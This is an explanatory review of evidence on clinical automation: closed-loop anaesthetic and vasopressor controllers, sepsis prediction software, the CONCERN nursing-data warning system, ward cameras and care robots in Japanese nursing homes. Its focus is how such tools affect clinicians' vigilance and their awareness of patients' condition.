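Eichhorn's summary (2026) of *Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia* covers 17 trials with 1,898 patients. The devices increased the time that BIS stayed within 10 points of the target by 17.6%, compared with clinicians who adjusted the dose by hand. Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* reports that they reduced the time patients spent too deeply anaesthetised by 17.2%, so nearly all of the gain seems to have come from avoiding overly deep anaesthesia. Anaesthetists working by hand have reason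 to give too much rather than too little, because a patient who is too lightly anaesthetised may remember the operation. Very deep anaesthesia also has risks, including unstable blood pressure and confusion afterwards.

Individual trials cover very different patients and treatments. A French trial from 2014 compared automated with manual dosing in 36 patients having surgery on the chest or blood vessels. Coeckelenbergh, Soucy-Proulx and colleagues (2024), in *Tight control of mean arterial pressure using a closed loop system*, studied 53 patients in intensive care after major abdominal surgery, mostly liver transplants. For two hours, either a nurse or an automated controller adjusted norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Hureau, Caillau and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, automated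 the dosing of the painkiller remifentanil for 52 adults having burn surgery.

| Trial | Drug adjusted | Reading | On target, automated | On target, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French trial (2014) | Propofol and remifentanil | BIS | 94% | 74% |
| Coeckelenbergh and colleagues | Norepinephrine | Mean blood pressure | 80% | 42% |
| Hureau and colleagues | Remifentanil | BIS | 37% | 43% |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant. That device was guided by an index of the body's response to pain but scored on the BIS, which depends heavily on propofol. In the other two trials, researchers scored the device on the same number that guided it. A device can do very well on such a measure even if the number is a poor guide to the patient's condition.

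The norepinephrine result is also less dramatic than it looks. The controller kept the typical patient on target for 96 of the 120 minutes, compared with 50 for nurses. But the target was a mean pressure of 80 to 90 mmHg, which is higher than usual, and the researchers acknowledge that nurses may have been used to aiming lower. The median patient in each group spent no time below 65 mmHg, the level at which doctors had treated low pressure during the operation. Three of the researchers own part of the company that developed the controller.

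*Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) pooled this trial with five others, totalling 215 patients. Controllers increased the share of time on target by 34 percentage points and cut the share with low blood pressure by 18 points. The review found no significant difference in complications, but the trials were far too small to rule one out, and the estimate for major complications is compatible with anything from an 85% reduction to more than a tripling. Most of the trials followed patients for only a few hours.

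The machines also reduce manual work, though perhaps by less than the number of adjustments they make would suggest. The French team counted significantly fewer manual adjustments with automation. In another trial, on sedation in intensive care, the controller adjusted propofol about 39 times an hour and remifentanil about 40 times, while staff working by hand adjusted propofol about twice an hour and remifentanil about once. The controller therefore spared staff only about three adjustments an hour. Much of the benefit probably comes from small corrections that staff would not have made by hand.

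### A bleeding patient with a steady blood pressure

In a hypothetical case, a woman is in intensive care after liver surgery, and a controller adjusts her norepinephrine to hold her mean blood pressure at 65 mmHg. At two o'clock she needs 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Then a vessel starts to bleed inside her abdomen. By three o'clock the controller has raised the dose to 0.20, and her pressure is still 65, so a clinician watching only her blood pressure could miss the bleeding.

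Ignoring the small pressure in the veins, mean pressure is roughly the blood flow from the heart multiplied by the resistance of the vessels. With made-up but plausible values,

at two o'clock: 5.0 litres a minute × 13 = 65 mmHg

at three o'clock: 3.25 litres a minute × 20 = 65 mmHg

The patient's heart is pumping 35% less blood, but norepinephrine has narrowed her vessels enough to compensate, so anyone watching only her blood pressure sees no change. She needs someone to find the bleeding and replace what she has lost, which *Development of a vasopressor control module for testing hemorrhagic shock resuscitation controllers* describes as the basis of treatment. More norepinephrine will not do either of these things. Once the controller reaches its maximum dose, her pressure may fall quickly, and that could be the first sign her nurse notices.

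Other displays would have shown the problem an hour earlier. The pump rates below are based on the solution that Coeckelenbergh's team used, which contained 32 micrograms of norepinephrine per millilitre.

| Display | Two o'clock | Three o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure | 65 mmHg | 65 mmHg |
| Norepinephrine dose | 0.05 µg/kg/min | 0.20 µg/kg/min |
| Pump rate | 6.6 ml an hour | 26.3 ml an hour |
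| Blood flow from the heart | 5.0 litres a minute | 3.25 litres a minute |

A monitor that estimates blood flow gives the most direct evidence, but not every patient has one. The pump's dose rate is available for every patient on a controller. A nurse who has just come on shift can't tell from "26.3" that the rate has quadrupled, so the screen should plot the dose over time, directly under the blood pressure. An alarm could also sound whenever the dose doubles within half an hour, though this would add another alarm to the ward.

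Heart rate is a less dependable sign of bleeding. It often rises, but beta-blockers can prevent this, and half of the patients in the automated group of Coeckelenbergh's trial had been taking them before surgery. Falling urine output and rising lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, tend to come later. Software that warns staff but leaves treatment to them could also miss the bleeding if it reads only vital signs.

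A nurse adjusting the drug by hand might also have kept the pressure near 65. But she would have had to raise the dose three times in an hour, in steps of 0.05, each time because the pressure had dipped, and by the third she would probably have asked why. The controller removes both the dips and the need to respond to them. The patient is better off at 65 than at 50 while somebody looks for the bleeding, but the danger is that a steady pressure gives nobody a reason to look.

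Adding more automated control loops could make this worse. *Development and evaluation of an automated phenylephrine delivery system* (2025) added a vasopressor to a system that already adjusted the anaesthetic, the painkiller and the muscle relaxant. *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension* (2025), a trial with 79 patients, automated fluids alongside a similar system. If a machine also replaces lost volume, blood flow may be maintained for a while as well, and the pump totals become the main clue to the loss.

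### Taking over when the device fails

Closed-loop devices fail in fairly ordinary ways. In an early trial that Felippe's team reviews, staff had to interrupt automated control in 7 of 60 patients, mainly because shivering spoiled the blood pressure cuff readings. Connections between monitor and pump have also failed. When the signal drops out, some software keeps using the last valid reading. This is reasonable for a few seconds but hazardous for longer, because the controller keeps dosing for a blood pressure the patient may no longer have.

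Whoever takes over then has to know what the machine was doing. Norepinephrine wears off within minutes. If the pump stops while the bleeding patient is on 0.20, her pressure will fall much further than it would have an hour earlier. A nurse who is out of the loop and thinks the patient is still on 0.05 won't expect that, and will have very little time to respond.

Felippe and colleagues write that studies often describe takeover delays without measuring them. A brief search found no studies that timed an anaesthetist taking over from a failed drug controller, though some may exist. The clinical trials provide little evidence about these delays. Coeckelenbergh and colleagues saw no controller failures, and an investigator stayed in the patient's room throughout for safety, a level of staffing a normal ward could not provide.

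Some studies report how often people overrode the machine. *From Data to Decisions* describes a pilot study of McSleepy, a system that ran the whole anaesthetic for heart surgery, in which 16 of 20 patients needed no manual override. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* reports that a sedation system ran without an override in 95% of cases in another group of 20 patients, who were having a heart valve replaced. These results are encouraging about the machines' performance, but they can't show whether the anaesthetists were paying attention, because people also don't override a machine when they fail to notice its error.

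Sedasys, a commercial sedation machine, raised the question of takeover. It gave propofol to patients having a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper gut. Gapinski reports in *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* (2016) that a nurse or doctor could run it with no anaesthesia professional in the room. The machine tracked vital signs and used the patient's responses to sounds to control the depth of sedation, according to *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*. The US regulator, the FDA, rejected it in 2010 over safety concerns and approved it in 2013 on condition that an anaesthesia professional was on call. The patient's safety could depend on how close that person was, but Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who chaired the committee of American anaesthesiologists that reviewed the machine, told Gapinski that nobody was sure whether "on call" meant in the room, a few minutes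 away or somewhere in the building.

Ethicon, the Johnson & Johnson company that sold Sedasys, withdrew it in March 2016, less than a year into a limited launch, and denied that safety was a reason. Gapinski points to poor sales forecasts, a restructuring at the parent company, tight limits on which patients were eligible, and American payment rules under which hospitals paid for the machine without earning an extra fee. A Seattle hospital that had used it for more than 8,000 procedures regretted the withdrawal. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* attributes a 2015 recall to disinfectants that damaged the plastic of the control unit. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that automated sedation was dangerous, or that staff had stopped watching.

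### Where the freed attention goes

There is a good case for automating this work, since a controller doesn't tire or get called away to other patients. Felippe's team reports that clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond to low blood pressure, while the fastest controllers complete a cycle, from detection to effect, in 10 to 30 seconds. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* adds that machines can take over tasks that need constant attention but little thought, leaving clinicians free to plan the patient's care.

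Staff overload is also part of the argument. Coeckelenbergh's team describes intensive care as "often overworked", and the developers of the controller for bleeding patients have in mind disasters with too few skilled staff. But the trials described here didn't compare busy staff with less busy staff, so they can't show whether workload affects how much people rely on the machine.

The argument that automation frees clinicians' attention assumes that they will give that attention to the patient. *Fully automated life support*, which reports an experiment on healthy pigs, also assumes this when it states that automation gives caregivers more time for the overall picture. The experiment could not test this because the researchers did not allow anyone to intervene in the treatment.

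In the French trial, an observer counted how often the anaesthetist looked at the BIS monitor or the controller, and the count was lower with automation. The researchers treated this as a reduction in workload, but someone studying complacency might call it less checking. Fewer looks may well have been warranted, since the BIS was in range 94% of the time. The count doesn't show where the anaesthetists looked instead.

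Clinicians direct some of their spare attention away from the patient. Observers saw nurse anaesthetists and trainee doctors doing potentially distracting things in most operations, most commonly using the internet for personal reasons, though these activities took up only 2% of the time. Workload was lower during the periods with distractions. Surprisingly, staff responded more slowly to a vigilance test in operations without any distractions. Those operations may have been more demanding, or staff may be fairly good at choosing a safe moment to look at their phones. Clinicians with a lighter workload are therefore not necessarily watching the patient, though a brief look away doesn't prove that they have lost track of the patient's condition.

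The nearest simulator evidence concerns record keeping, another routine task that machines have taken over. *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping* cites an earlier experiment in which anaesthetists were no slower to notice abnormal values on a monitor when a machine or an assistant kept the record. This fits Bainbridge's view that people can write down numbers without taking them in. It is weaker evidence about automated dosing, because choosing a dose requires interpreting the number.

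*"Vigilance" Discussed by ASA Panel*, the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) report of an old discussion, suggests giving people regular manual tasks, real or simulated, to counter the complacency that comes with reliable machines. Loeb (1995), in *APSF Grant Funds OR Vigilance Studies*, explained that few studies had examined vigilance in anaesthesia, partly because researchers had no accepted way to measure it.

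In *Visual Attention of Anesthesia Providers in Simulated Anesthesia Emergencies*, Ljubenovic, Said and colleagues (2022) used eye tracking to measure where staff look. They attribute two-thirds of preventable complications in anaesthesia to inadequate situation awareness. In *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, anaesthetists wore an eye tracker while they anaesthetised a manikin. The researchers suddenly lowered its heart rate from 74 to 51 beats per minute, then asked questions that covered all three of Endsley's levels of situation awareness.

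The same methods would work for a drug controller. Researchers could randomly assign anaesthetists to run a simulated operation by hand or with automation, then make the manikin bleed while its pressure stays near 65. They would record how long each anaesthetist looked at the pumps, the surgical field, the patient and their phone. They would stop the simulation and ask for the current norepinephrine dose, whether it had been rising or falling, the likely cause and what would happen next. In a separate run, the pump would fail, and researchers would time how long each anaesthetist took to notice and to restore the pressure. Repeating the runs with extra tasks would test the effect of overload, and a third group could see the dose plotted under the pressure.

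If anaesthetists with the controller use the time it frees to look at the patient, they should discover the bleeding sooner. If the steady blood pressure reassures them, they should discover it later, and the group with the plotted dose would show how much of that delay a better screen could remove.

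## Software that watches for patients getting worse

Unlike a patient in surgery, who has an anaesthetist present throughout, a patient on a general ward may go hours without seeing a nurse and can get much worse in that time. Many hospitals therefore run software that estimates each patient's risk from the electronic record and alerts staff when the risk rises. The software leaves treatment to clinicians, but it can take over deciding which patient to check next. A nurse who decides this herself has to keep some idea of how all her patients are doing.

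### What nurses notice and what a score receives

*When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22 articles on how nurses come to suspect that a patient is deteriorating. A nurse who knows the patient can compare him with how he was earlier, using what she sees, hears and feels as well as his vital signs. Several of the studies the paper cites found that nurses often became worried before there was any measurable change.

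Most warning scores use only a few facts about a patient: breathing rate, oxygen level, heart rate, blood pressure and temperature. Some add pain or level of consciousness. Britain's NEWS2 adds up points for abnormal values, while in Australia's Between the Flags, any single value that crosses a limit triggers a response. *Piloting a Nurse-Led Critical Care Outreach Service* lists signs that make nurses worry, which can be compared with the inputs to a typical score.

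| Sign that worries nurses | What a typical score receives |
|---|---|
| Change in breathing | The rate, but not the sound or the effort |
| Change in circulation | Heart rate and blood pressure, but not pale or clammy skin |
| Violent shivering | Temperature, if someone measures it |
| Confusion or agitation | At most, a rough level of consciousness |
| Pain | A pain rating, on some charts |
| The patient says he feels unwell | Nothing |
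| Recovery isn't going as expected | Usually nothing |
| The nurse is sure something is wrong but can't say why | Nothing, unless the chart has a box for worry |

Even the breathing rate reaches the software only after someone counts it and types it in. A score based only on the latest reading is also the same for 24 breaths a minute whether the previous reading was 16 or 23, so it doesn't account for the rise from 16 that was the warning sign for the man in bed 6.

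Some charts have a box for worry, so that a nurse can call for help while the patient's measurements are still normal. At one hospital, nearly a quarter of calls to the rapid response team, which comes to the bedside of deteriorating patients, came from a nurse's worry rather than a measured trigger. That figure doesn't show how often the worried nurses were right. In another study that Byrne and colleagues describe, many nurses did not call the team even though they were concerned and knew that the patient met the criteria. An automatic alert to a doctor could help such patients even when the nurse already knows they meet the criteria.

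### The 2021 test of Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a common target for such software because early treatment saves lives. Epic, an American company that sells electronic record systems, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. The stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

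Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The Epic Sepsis Model's area under the curve, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups, was 0.63. Given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the model would score the one with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and frequently raised false alarms. The missed cases numbered more than 1,600.

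Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Results also varied between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the model found areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

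These numbers come from a version that Epic has since replaced. The second version, released in November 2022 according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, is trained on each hospital's own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They mention another weakness of the old version, which counted antibiotics as a warning sign. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so some alerts may have told them something they knew.

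The new version outperformed the old one at every site, with areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still had the original. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports Epic's claim that studies in clinical settings have found better outcomes with its model, but the 2026 test did not measure whether patients lived longer.

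### What silence is worth

To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues chose 60% as the share of sepsis cases the software should catch, and set each site's alert threshold to match. A hospital could catch more cases by setting a lower threshold, but staff would get more false alarms. At the University of Michigan, where the model was least accurate, 1,000 visits would have gone roughly as follows.

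| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 25 | 163 | 13% |
| No alert | 16 | 796 | 2% |

A patient's risk of sepsis is about 4% before anyone checks the software, and 2% if the software gives no alert. If staff assumed that patients without an alert were safe and stopped checking them for sepsis, they would miss 16 of the 41 cases. Based on the original model's results from 2021, they would have missed two-thirds of cases.

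Among patients without an alert, 98% don't develop sepsis. But 96% of all patients never develop it, so software that never raised an alert would be right almost as often. If a night nurse has twelve patients and no alerts, a 2% risk for each patient means there is about a one in five chance that at least one of them will develop sepsis during their stay (1 − 0.98^12, if the risks are independent).

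The table leaves out patients who became septic within an hour of arriving and before their blood count was back, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the software caught from 60% to 42%. The lower figure matters less for a ward, because patients who are septic on arrival are usually in the emergency department, where staff are already examining them.

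The study also can't detect the failure that matters most here, which is staff missing sepsis because the software gave no alert. It counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture (a test for infection) and given antibiotics. If the lack of an alert reassured the nurse and nobody tested a patient who had sepsis, the study would record that patient as not having it and count the software as correct.

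### False alarms on the ward

For every patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours, the new model produced 21 to 35 scores above the alert threshold. Many of these were repeats, since the software recalculates every 15 minutes and a patient who stays above the threshold for eight hours produces 32 high scores. Staff would see far fewer alerts if repeats were silenced for eight hours. Most of the remaining alerts would be false, because only 13% to 26% of the patients who ever crossed the threshold developed sepsis.

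People stop responding to alarms that are usually false, as with the prescribing alerts in San Francisco. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in Sacramento, says in the Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* that "It's hard to even tell when it's accurate and when it's not". The article reports that such systems have flagged a bowel movement as an emergency.

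The same nurse could easily have both alarm fatigue and false reassurance, trusting the software too little when it alerts and too much when it doesn't. At Michigan's rates, 87% of patients with alerts don't have sepsis, and neither do 98% of patients without alerts. She could learn from experience to dismiss the alerts and to assume that patients without them don't have sepsis. She would then have stopped looking for sepsis herself while getting almost no benefit from the software.

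Alarms can also draw a nurse's attention away from a patient right beside her. A nurse interviewed for *Digital Gaze and Vicarious Trauma Among Intensive Care Unit Nurses* recalled "doing nursing care while staring at the monitor" for fear of missing a critical change. She wasn't complacent, since she was checking constantly, but she may have missed signs she could have seen in the patient's face.

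### Using nurses' worry as data

CONCERN, a warning system led by researchers at Columbia University, estimates a patient's risk of getting worse mainly from what nurses do. Nurses write comments about worrying patients throughout the electronic record, but other staff rarely look at them, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. On a paper chart, a nurse could show concern by circling a value in red or clipping a coloured sheet to the front, and the developers wanted to give the whole team a similar signal.

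*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes software that analyzes the past 12 hours of a patient's record. It tracks how often and when nurses took vital signs, commented on them and wrote notes, because a nurse who wakes a patient at three in the morning for an extra blood pressure reading probably has a reason. The software also uses the content of the notes and checks whether nurses gave drugs prescribed for use only when needed, or withheld drugs that were due.

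A formula weights these factors and turns them into a colour in the list of patients. Green means low risk, yellow means increased risk without signs of active deterioration, and red means the patient is showing those signs. The developers aimed for 2–3% of patients to be red and 20–25% yellow. The icon stays grey for a patient's first 12 hours. It doesn't interrupt staff, who can click on it to see the reasons for the colour and the trend over 72 hours. In earlier tests on past records, CONCERN was about as accurate as a common score based on vital signs, but it detected deterioration 42 hours sooner.

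The trial by Rossetti and colleagues, published in 2025, randomly assigned wards to show the colours or not. Assigning individual patients would have made it harder to keep the two groups separate, because the same staff care for several patients at once. The trial ran for a year in 74 hospital units, including intensive care, and covered 60,893 hospital stays, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*.

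| Outcome | With CONCERN, compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 0.55% against 0.95%, with a 35.6% lower risk as published in 2025 |
| Length of stay | 4% shorter after a correction in 2026 (first reported as 11.2%) |
| Sepsis | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | About 25% more likely |

NEJM Journal Watch calculates that one fewer patient died for every 250 on wards that had the system. If the two groups were the same size, that is roughly 120 fewer deaths over the trial. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reported that stays were more than half a day shorter, but the corrected estimate is about six hours on a six-day stay.

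The extra transfers to intensive care may be a good sign if staff moved patients before they collapsed, but some of those patients may have recovered on the ward anyway. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher who admires the trial, asks in UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* whether such a rescue "was ever going to be needed". The lower death rate suggests that many of the transfers were worthwhile.

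CONCERN's result stands out from the other trials. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, pooled randomised trials of warning systems outside intensive care. For predictive software, the odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care, with a 95% credible interval from 0.61 to 2.31. That range includes both a large benefit and serious harm. The pool excludes CONCERN because no separate estimate exists for its ordinary wards. Random assignment is also hard to maintain in ward trials. In the CoMET trial, clinicians preferred to move patients who seemed sicker to beds where the software's display was on, which undid part of the random assignment.

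A one-third reduction in deaths is a surprisingly large effect for a coloured icon, so the trial needs repeating elsewhere. But it measured deaths in tens of thousands of patients, which makes it much stronger evidence than a test of how accurately software predicts sepsis.

The trial plan included a prediction of better "team-based situational awareness" but no test of what staff knew about their patients. The planned measures were deaths, days in hospital, cardiac arrests, transfers, readmissions, and whether staff said they understood and trusted the software. A doctor who sees yellow may well learn that a nurse is worried, but the nurse whose extra checks caused the yellow presumably learns less from it.

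### If nurses check less because the software is watching

CONCERN works only if nurses act on their worries. Suppose a nurse normally takes a patient's vital signs every four hours, or three times in 12 hours. Tonight he looks wrong to her, so she takes three extra sets and adds a comment, and his icon turns yellow. On another ward, a nurse who has come to rely on the colours has the same vague doubt about a similar patient, but she sees green and skips the extra checks. His record shows only the three routine sets, as a healthy patient's would, so his icon stays green, and she takes this as confirmation that she was right not to worry.

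This danger is an inference from how the software works, and a brief search found no study that tested it. If it happened during the trial, it evidently didn't cancel the benefit, at least not within a year. Reliance could take longer to develop and might grow as nurses who had never worked without the colours joined the wards.

Overload could weaken the data even if nobody trusts the software too much. Gleason notes that nurses on a hectic shift may take vital signs on time but enter them late, so the software would get its information late when staff most needed help. She also suggests that nurses might be encouraged to show their worry by recording more, which would strengthen the signal. *Setting the Next Vital Sign Observation Interval as a Learning Objective* notes that, as patients' risk rises, the frequency of checks often departs from the protocol, partly because of workload. Few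 recorded checks may therefore mean that a patient is well or that the nurse is busy with someone else.

Researchers could test for reliance using records that hospitals already keep. CONCERN has a silent mode, in which it calculates scores without showing them. A study could compare how many unscheduled checks nurses make on equally ill patients when the colours are visible and when they are hidden. If nurses made fewer of these checks when they could see green, the software would be weakening the data it uses. Epic's newer sepsis model might have a milder version of this problem, since it also uses vital signs and nursing assessments.

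### When the numbers look normal

Hospitals can automate measurements so that they don't depend on nurses to take them. At the Catharina Hospital in the Netherlands, researchers are testing a camera for patients recovering from heart surgery. It estimates heart rate from tiny colour changes in the face and breathing from movements of the chest. Nurses on the ward check vital signs three times a day, which leaves gaps of about eight hours. The camera would fill those gaps and could also replace the nurses' checks.

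For *Promoting User Involvement to Foster Technological Citizenship in the Digitizing Healthcare Domain*, Gardenier, Cramer and van Est (2025) interviewed eleven of the nurses. The nurses were mostly positive about detecting problems earlier, but many feared that colleagues would skip patients who had no wound to dress and didn't ask for anything. One said that a patient who has lost hope recovers half as fast, and "you won't see that with figures". Others thought they would still visit patients often enough for other reasons.

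The nurses were describing what they expected, since the camera had not yet replaced their rounds. But they identified a drawback that a trial of the camera's accuracy would miss. When a nurse feeds a patient or takes his temperature, she can also notice other things, such as that he has gone grey. If the hospital adds the camera and keeps the visits, it gets both kinds of information. But it will be tempted to drop the visits, because one of the project's aims is to reduce nurses' workload.

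Nurses interviewed for the studies in *Nurses' experiences with inhospital continuous monitoring of vital signs in general wards* feared that once a ward had continuous monitoring, intensive care would send patients back sooner or be reluctant to take them. The ward would then have sicker patients, which could add to the overload that monitoring was meant to relieve.

Michael Kennedy, an intensive care nurse in San Diego, told Cockerell that he relies on how a patient looks or says something. He fears that new nurses who get prompts all day won't develop this intuition, which would be a case of never-skilling. He also said that nurses used to fill in a questionnaire that sorted patients into low, medium and high need for care. The hospital replaced it with software that gives a number such as 240, and nobody told the nurses what counted as high. When the hospital delegated this decision to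 software, the nurses lost their say in it and a reason to think through each patient's needs.

In a survey reported by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of nurses whose hospitals used automated predictions of outcomes, complications and discharge needs said they couldn't change the scores to reflect their own judgment. That would make it harder for a nurse to act on what she knows, however closely she follows a patient's condition. Kennedy belongs to National Nurses United, a union that Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* describes as unusually opposed to AI. His account may be accurate, but we can't tell from one member's experience how common such problems are or whether patients came to harm.

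### Virtual nurses and generated notes

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional nurse called Susan through a night shift. While she is checking a patient in room 403, a virtual nurse, whose name and location she never learns, sends her to room 412 because a patient there might fall. Later she checks another patient's computer-generated summaries and orders for mistakes. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI, including an on-screen "AI nurse" that is supposed to help discharge patients.

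Wells and Park based Susan's night on real nurses' experiences and drew on focus groups for their list of the tools. This method is good for identifying kinds of problems, but it can't show how often they occur, because a composite character can face a year's worth of a real nurse's problems in one night. The institute is also campaigning for change, and it calls its health research "action-oriented" in *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*.

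Still, the scene in room 403 shows how nurses could lose track of a patient without anyone being careless. The virtual nurse knows that the patient in 412 is restless but can't touch him. Susan can, but the alert gives her only an instruction, so she may not know what he was doing ten minutes ago. She has also broken off her check in 403. Finding out whether patients are safer overall would require measuring, on real wards, how many falls the alerts prevent and how many interrupted checks nurses fail to finish.

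Nurses may remember less about their patients when software writes the summaries for them. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* reports that one hospital group cut the time nurses spent on end-of-shift notes by 83%. At that rate, a twelve-minute note would take two. Nothing is lost if the nurse spent the other ten minutes typing, but if she used them to work out what had changed since the evening, she may now go home without having done so, and the next nurse will get a summary that nobody has thought through.

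Whether clinicians lose track of a patient's condition probably depends on what the software writes. Little is likely to be lost if it only copies numbers, as with automated anaesthetic records. More may be lost if it writes handover notes, because a nurse writing one has to decide what matters.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign nurses to write their own handover notes or to correct generated ones, then take the notes away and ask the nurses which patients had got worse and why. They could also leave one important change out of each generated note. Adding it from memory would show that a nurse still knows her patient, while a nurse who relies on the chart to find it would miss any change that nobody had entered.

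Generated notes could also affect CONCERN, which uses frequent notes as a sign that nurses are worried. If software wrote a full note for every patient every few hours, the number of notes would no longer show which patients worried their nurses. The same would apply to the number of vital sign readings if a camera recorded them around the clock. This too is an inference, but a hospital that bought all three systems would need to check for it.

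## Care robots and bed sensors in nursing homes

The Dutch nurses were guessing what would happen if a camera took over some of their rounds, but many Japanese nursing homes already have devices that monitor residents in bed. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) reports a government survey in which 32% of workers who had used such devices said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. It is harder to establish whether these workers also know less about the residents.

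### What the homes bought

Japan expects to be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040, and its government has subsidised care robots since 2015. The official definition of a care robot is a device that senses, decides and acts physically. The official categories also include monitoring systems, which researchers call "monitoring robots", although a bed sensor that only sends an alert is closer to the warning software on a hospital ward. Eggleston and colleagues counted the devices in 857 nursing homes in 2017.

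| Device | Share of homes | What it does | Care decision it could take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring device | 14.9% | Reports that a resident has got up, fallen or needs help; some record sleep and breathing | Whether to visit a room |
| Lifting aid | 7.7% | Helps a worker move a resident, for example from bed to wheelchair | Hardly any |
| Mobility aid | 5.3% | Helps a resident walk, bathe or use the toilet | Perhaps whether the resident needs a helper |
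| Communication robot | 2.8% | Talks to residents or entertains them | Hardly any |

About a quarter of the homes had at least one of these. Only the monitoring device routinely takes over a decision. Night workers otherwise choose which rooms to check or follow a schedule that covers them all. A worker who has the device may go in only when she gets an alert, in which case the sensor determines which residents she doesn't check.

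### Three robots at Sakura

James Wright, who studied care robots in Japan for his doctorate, followed trials of three machines at a publicly funded home he calls Sakura. Nearly all of its residents had dementia or a physical disability. Hug is a lifting machine, something like a small forklift. Paro is a robotic baby seal that responds to sound and touch, and Pepper is a humanoid robot that was supposed to help with recreation.

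Staff at the home lifted some residents eight times a day, and 86% of the staff complained of back pain. But they also had to look after the robots, which added to their work and spoiled some of the moments they found most meaningful. The director decided that none of the three robots had saved enough labour, and the home returned them.

A lifting machine can become a burden even if it adds only a little time to each lift. If fetching it and strapping the resident in took three minutes longer than lifting by hand, eight lifts a day would add 24 minutes per resident, or four hours for ten residents. The extra time might still be worthwhile to protect workers' backs, but not for a home that wanted the machine to save time.

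In AAGE's *Relatives and Robots*, an interview about his book *Robots Won't Save Japan*, Wright says he wanted to push back against the dominant story of how successful care robots are, so he was not a neutral observer. His descriptions of the residents suggest that Paro may have helped them more than he or the staff acknowledged. Still, his fieldwork covers a home that sent its robots back, which surveys of robot owners would miss.

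The trials offer little evidence about whether staff lose track of residents' conditions, because the robots never took over enough work to leave staff uninvolved in care. The trials also didn't include bed sensors, which account for many of the positive results in the larger studies.

### Fewer restraints and pressure ulcers

In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston used surveys of Japanese homes from early 2020 and early 2022 and found that robot adoption was associated with less use of restraints and fewer pressure ulcers, the sores people get from lying too long in one position. ITIF's summary of the study, *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), reports a 26% decrease in pressure ulcers and a 7% decrease in falls at night, but gives no figure for restraints.

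According to a Cato Institute brief on the same research, the reductions in restraint use and pressure ulcers were clearest for monitoring devices. Mobility robots were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail residents tried to move around more.

A sensor could reduce the use of restraints because a worker who gets a warning when a confused resident tries to stand has less reason to strap him in. The reduction in pressure ulcers is harder to explain, because a sensor doesn't turn anyone over in bed. Lee and colleagues report that robots took a growing share of some tasks and that workers shifted their effort to "human touch" care, which might include turning residents more often.

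But the homes chose whether to buy robots, and those that did may already have been better run. In the 2017 data, homes with robots were more likely to have a human resources manager and to be raising wages to keep staff. Such homes might well prevent more ulcers even without sensors. The homes also reported their own results, and the pandemic disrupted care between the two surveys. Eggleston and colleagues, three of whom ran the earlier study, describe its results as correlational and not necessarily causal.

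### What the subsidies can prove

To better estimate the robots' effect on staffing, Eggleston and colleagues used the subsidies as a natural experiment. Japan's prefectures typically paid half the price of a robot, up to about $1,000, but some planned to subsidise many robots and others none. If the subsidies affected staffing only by getting homes to adopt robots, comparing prefectures should show the robots' effect.

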